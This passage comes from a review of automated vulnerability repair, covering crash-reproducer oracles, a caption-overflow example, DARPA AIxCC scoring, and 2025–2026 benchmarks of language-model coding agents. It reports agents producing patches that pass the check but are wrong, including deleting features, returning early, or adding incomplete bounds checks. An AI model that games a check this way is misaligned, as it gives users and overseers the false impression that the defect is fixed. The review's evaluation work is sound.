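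A survival check alone, like a crash filter, would accept a patch that always leaves the function early. ClearView avoids this because its patches don't change what the program does as long as the index stays between 0 and 15. A patch can cause a regression only on inputs that break this invariant, and none appeared in the normal runs. Because ClearView limits the change in advance, it doesn't have to search, as FuzzRepair does, for inputs on which a patch changes normal behaviour.

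How well ClearView protects a program depends on the runs it learned from. If those runs missed a rare but legitimate use of index 16, the patch will break that use. Too few normal runs can also leave ClearView without the invariant it needs, as happened at first with one of the Firefox vulnerabilities.

ClearView eventually patched 9 of the 10 Firefox vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues counted at least 4 correct patches, a far higher share than they found for GenProg, RSRepair or AE. The hired attackers' 57 ordinary web pages were important because they tested what Firefox displayed as well as whether it kept running. ClearView had not learned from these pages, so they served as held-out tests of normal behaviour. A patch that stopped Firefox from displaying a common kind of content would probably have failed on some of them.

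## What the evidence predicted for crash reproducers, and how it has held up

The hired attackers tested ClearView's patches on ordinary web pages as well as on attacks, but a tool that repairs a vulnerability from a fuzzer's report often has only the attack to test its patches on. Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues, who built FuzzRepair, note that vulnerability repair often starts with a single failing test, the exploit. They call the absence of a crash a weak oracle.

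The reproducer oracle is in effect a validation suite with one failing test, no passing tests and no expected output. It is weaker even than a check for an exit code of 0, because the program can stop with an error code and still pass. (It has to allow this, since reporting an error is often the right response to a malformed file.)

### Five predictions

Qi and colleagues wrote that weak proxies were the source of the error in GenProg's results, and that producing correct patches takes information beyond passing the tests. The rule that follows, never to accept a patch on its exit code alone, is a short inference from this. Most of the earlier studies concerned ordinary bugs, so applying their results to crash reproducers takes a further inference. Five predictions seem reasonable:

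1. Tools will produce far more accepted patches than correct ones. This is an inference from the libtiff tests, where most of the patches that passed an exit-code check produced wrong output.
2. Deleting code or returning early will be enough to pass. This is an inference from Kali, which satisfied whole test suites that way for a quarter of the benchmark's bugs.
3. Tools that can write more kinds of patch will find more wrong patches as well as more right ones. Long and Rinard reported this for test suites, and extending it to crash reproducers is an inference.
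4. Extra crashing inputs will expose incomplete fixes but not lost features. This is an inference from how Opad and Fix2Fit work and from what they rejected.
5. Repairs aimed at one kind of fault will be correct more often than general ones. Qi and colleagues wrote this themselves. Besides ClearView, they cite RCV, a tool that handles only divisions by zero and null pointers. For most of the 18 published vulnerabilities in its evaluation, the program then behaved exactly as it did with the developers' patch.

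### Four patches for one overflow

A hypothetical image viewer reads files that may end with a caption. One byte gives the caption's length, and the text follows. The format allows up to 16 bytes of text.

```
1  int read_caption(const unsigned char *in, struct image *img) {
2      size_t len = in[0];
3      char *buf = malloc(16);
4      memcpy(buf, in + 1, len);
5      img->caption = buf;
6      img->caption_len = len;
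7      return 0;
8  }
```

Line 3 reserves 16 bytes on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. Line 4 copies `len` bytes without checking that they fit. The crash reproducer is a file with a 40-byte caption. Copying that caption writes 24 bytes past the end of the buffer, so AddressSanitizer stops the program. If `read_caption` returns anything other than 0, the viewer does not open the file.

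The table shows results for four patches. Each oracle also includes the checks to its left. The regression tests use two files, one with no caption and one with the caption "Sunset". The output comparison runs the fuzzer's files through both the patched viewer and a viewer with a reference fix, a patch already known to be correct.

| Patch | Effect | Reproducer only | Plus fuzzing with a sanitizer | Plus regression tests | Plus output comparison |
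|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the call to `read_caption` | shows no captions | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Insert `return -1;` after line 2 | refuses every file with a caption | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Insert `if (len >= 16) return -1;` after line 2 | refuses valid 16-byte captions | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Insert `if (len > 16) return -1;` after line 2 | correct | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

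Fuzzing rejects none of the four patches, because none of them lets the buffer overflow. It would reject a patch that blocks only 40-byte captions, since a 41-byte caption would still cause an overflow.

The regression tests catch the deleted call and the early return only because one of the test files has a caption. The overly strict check passes until the comparison reaches a file whose caption is exactly 16 bytes long. A fuzzer should find such a file quickly because the caption's length is stored in a single byte.

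The comparison should leave out files that crash the unpatched viewer, because safe patches can handle them differently. For example, a patch that fixes the overflow by keeping only the first 16 bytes of a long caption behaves differently from the reference fix on the 40-byte file, though both are safe.

### How DARPA's competition scored patches

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, each with a system that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in C and Java projects without human help. According to *SoK*, a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), the scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of them by hand so that language models could not have seen the fixes in training.

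In the AIxCC semifinal, the organisers scored each patch against a single crash reproducer. The *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes a much stronger oracle for the final. A patch had to compile and pass all the available functional tests. The organisers then ran it on crash reproducers from all the teams as well as their own, and reviewed patches after the round. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a patching system, this review was manual, so stopping the crash and passing the tests was not enough.

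The guide also ruled out unrealistic patches that hide a problem, such as fixing a double free (releasing the same memory twice) by removing every call to `free`. Qi and colleagues had found patches much like this for wireshark and php in 2015.

A successful patch earned 6 points at the start of a challenge, falling steadily to 3 at the deadline. A crash reproducer earned at most 2. A failed patch earned nothing and lowered r, the share of the team's submissions for that challenge that were accurate. The organisers multiplied the team's points for the challenge by

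1 − (1 − r)⁴.

A team lost about 6% of its points if half its submissions were accurate, and 32% if only a quarter were. A few wrong patches therefore lowered the score only slightly, but a team could not gain by submitting large numbers of guesses.

Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of the penalty. It had more points before the deduction, but lost 16.3 and finished 8.7 behind. Second place paid $1.5 million more than third, according to DARPA's prize list. Wrong patches were only part of the cause, because duplicate patches and crash reproducers that didn't work also counted as inaccurate.

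### Acceptance and correctness in 2025 and 2026

Four studies report what happened to patches after they had stopped a crash.

Zhang, Park and colleagues ran two repair agents on the 63 vulnerabilities from the final. These agents are language models that can search code, edit it and run commands. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from the winning team. Each patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

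Members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, repeated the experiment with newer models in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). They tested ten combinations of agent and model on the same vulnerabilities and reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand. The two studies share several authors, so they are not independent.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report on its own system, states that the team submitted plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities and that the organisers awarded points for 31 of them after manual inspection.

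In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C and C++ projects. They moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent could not simply repeat a fix from its training data. They also wrote a reference fix for each vulnerability. Of the four studies, only this one separates patches that stop one crash from patches that also pass further automatic checks.

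| Study | Patches that passed the first checks | First checks | Later checks | Rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Park and colleagues, MultiRetrieval | 57 | compiling, reproducer, functional tests | expert review | 26 (46%) |
| Zhang, Park and colleagues, Claude Code | 53 | compiling, reproducer, functional tests | expert review | 20 (38%) |
| Team Atlanta, ten combinations | roughly 500 to 600 | compiling, reproducer, project tests | expert review | 145 (about 20–40% by combination) |
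| *ATLANTIS* | 42 | the team's internal tests | organisers' inspection | 11 (26%) |
| Shen and colleagues, 11 agents | about 1,950 | reproducer | other crashing inputs, unit tests, output comparison | about 890 (45%) |

(The totals for Team Atlanta and for Shen and colleagues are calculated from their published rates. The 11 patches in the *ATLANTIS* row may not all be wrong, since the rules also denied points to duplicates.)

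In every study, more patches were accepted than were correct, as predicted, but the gap was much smaller than in 2015. GenProg produced plausible patches for nine times as many bugs as it fixed correctly. For the agents in this table, the ratio is about 1.3 to 1.8. The difference between GenProg and the agents would be even larger if both had faced the same check, because GenProg's patches had passed whole test suites, while those in the last row had passed only a reproducer.

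The 45% in the last row is probably too high for vulnerabilities in general. Shen and colleagues chose only vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, because agents tend to patch where the program crashes. In SEC-bench, an older set of 300 vulnerabilities, only 92 had a fix outside those functions.

The number of crashes stopped is also a poor guide to which agent is best. Four agents stopped between 96% and 98% of the crashes but passed every check on between 42% and 59% of the tasks. One agent had the fourth-highest score on the reproducer but ranked eighth overall. GenProg's inflated count had distorted comparisons with other tools in the same way.

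Some researchers still check patches only with the reproducer, but they are more careful about what they claim. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes 23 patches that a prototype wrote for vulnerabilities in three codebases. Each patch stopped the reproducer from working, and removing the patch made it work again. The paper notes that this small sample doesn't measure whether the patches are correct in general.

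### Deletions and early returns

None of the four studies ran a tool like Kali that can only delete code, so nobody has measured how often a deletion would pass these reproducers. But Shen and colleagues report that some agents stopped the crash by deleting the faulty operation or the whole feature around it, and these patches passed the reproducer.

Deletion no longer explains most wrong patches. In 2015, 90% of the plausible patches from three tools amounted to deleting code. Shen and colleagues found that the most common fault was an incomplete check near the crash, which left other ways to trigger the same defect. Of the 81 patches from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that stopped the crash but failed later, 41 had this fault. They give no count for deletions. Some of the incomplete checks are early returns, but they run only under a condition.

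In Team Atlanta's review, the largest group of faults was 55 patches that changed or broke normal behaviour. The 2015 deletions caused the same kind of damage, but these edits were subtler, probably because language models have learned from code written by people, who don't usually fix a bug by removing a feature.

Deleting code was sometimes correct, as it had been for `substr_compare` in php. A few of the AIxCC vulnerabilities were backdoors that the organisers had planted, and the correct fix was to remove them.

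### Stronger models

Long and Rinard found that a larger search space contained more correct patches, but so many more wrong ones that SPR and Prophet did worse. A language model can write almost any patch, so its search space is far larger than that of either tool. If size were all that mattered, stronger models should produce more correct and more wrong patches.

Shen and colleagues used the same agent software, OpenHands, to test a weaker and a stronger model from each of three companies. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

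| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed every check | Stopped the crash but failed another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 33.8% |

Only the Gemini models fit the prediction. With the GPT and Claude models, the stronger version produced more correct patches and fewer wrong ones. Team Atlanta's results show the same pattern. In 2025, Claude Code produced correct patches for 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities and wrong ones for 20. The best combination in early 2026 produced about 45 correct patches, and its reported correctness rate of 80% implies about 11 wrong ones.

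This doesn't contradict Long and Rinard's measurements, because they counted every plausible patch in a search space, while an agent submits one patch per task. A model that writes a correct patch first serves the same purpose as Prophet's ranking, but does it better. The wrong patches are presumably still in the search space, but the model produces them less often.

Searching for longer helped little. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from $5 to $25 per task, the share of tasks Codex solved rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, and two other agents gained about as much. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

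Choosing among finished patches worked better. Team Atlanta gave a model several patches for the same vulnerability that had all passed the automatic checks, and asked it to pick the best. For almost every group size from three to ten, its choices were correct more often than the patches of any single agent. Smith and colleagues had gained almost nothing from a majority vote among GenProg's patches. A vote uses only the patched programs' outputs, whereas the model could also read the patches and compare how they dealt with the cause of the vulnerability.

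### What extra crashing inputs catch

Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each to find more inputs that trigger the same vulnerability. One started from the reproducer and stayed close to its path through the program, while the other explored freely. The first found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, and the second found 4. Fix2Fit had relied on the same idea of searching near the patched code.

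They then ran the patched programs on these inputs, and on harmless inputs that crashed neither the unpatched program nor the one with the reference fix. Their averages imply the following for every 100 patches that stopped the original crash:

- 21 failed on another input that triggers the same vulnerability.
- 25 passed on all the crashing inputs but changed the program's behaviour or introduced a new memory error.
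- 54 passed everything.

Extra crashing inputs exposed many incomplete fixes, but they missed more than half of the patches that failed. Checking for crashes on the harmless inputs added little. Across all tasks, 95.7% of the patched programs passed that check, while only 79.9% passed the unit tests and 75.5% produced the same output as the reference fix. This is close to what one would expect from Opad and Fix2Fit.

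Unit tests and output comparison also caught different faults. Without the output comparison, the average share of tasks solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and all 18 were wrong.

That review matters because a strict check can reject correct patches too. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that Meta released in 2025, compares the internal state of functions, but as Shen and colleagues point out, two programs can do the same thing with different internal states. *Decided or Open?* (2026) suggests an easy way to measure such errors. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, so if one of these copies fails, the fault is probably in the tests. The 18 Codex patches suggest that false rejections were rare in the output comparison, although they are a small sample from one agent.

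Some wrong patches still passed every check. Shen and colleagues reviewed the successful patches of two agents by hand and found that about 7% left part of the underlying defect in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) uses Barr and colleagues' terms to describe rerunning the reproducer, the developers' tests and a fuzzer as a complete check but not a sound one, because a patch can pass all three and still leave the defect reachable by another path.

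The results of the AIxCC teams are harder to interpret. Shellphish, whose system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, had a patch accuracy of 100%. FuzzingBrain also fuzzed its patched programs, but its accuracy was 23%. Zhang, Park and colleagues think Shellphish's strict filtering and the particular vulnerabilities it patched explain much of its accuracy. Shellphish earned about a third as many points for patches as the winner.

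The output comparison needs a reference fix, which nobody has for a new vulnerability. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one instead. This would work in the caption example, because the unpatched viewer handles 16-byte captions correctly. But this comparison can reject a correct patch if the defect also produces wrong output without a crash.

### Targeted repairs

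The evidence on narrow repairs is mixed, partly because "narrow" can mean different things. Qi and colleagues meant tools that repair one kind of fault, such as RCV. The AIxCC systems specialised in vulnerabilities, but had to handle 34 types of them.

In the 2025 final, specialisation seemed to help. The two highest-scoring teams had patch accuracies of 84% and 79%, compared with 54% for MultiRetrieval and 62% for Claude Code in the laboratory. A year later, Shen and colleagues found the opposite. Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck solved 43% and 30% of the tasks, while Codex solved 59% with the same model. Atlantis, the winning system, solved 48% on a budget four times as large. One of its agents could change only one function per patch. Shen and colleagues think that such limits helped older models but hinder newer ones.

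The specialised systems look better if the comparison includes only patches that stopped the crash. Among these, 64% of RoboDuck's patches passed every other check, compared with 61% of Codex's and 59% of Buttercup's. RoboDuck lost mainly because it often produced no working patch. Its model could end a run when its confidence was low, so RoboDuck may have skipped the hardest tasks, which would raise its 64% figure.

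Whether a patch is correct seems to depend more on the fault than on the tool. MultiRetrieval and Claude Code correctly patched 36 of the 63 AIxCC vulnerabilities between them. Zhang, Park and colleagues describe these as basic cases, in which the sanitizer report points to the cause and the fix follows a well-known pattern, such as a bounds check. Many of the wrong patches were for vulnerabilities where the program crashed far from the mistake, or where a correct fix required project-specific knowledge.
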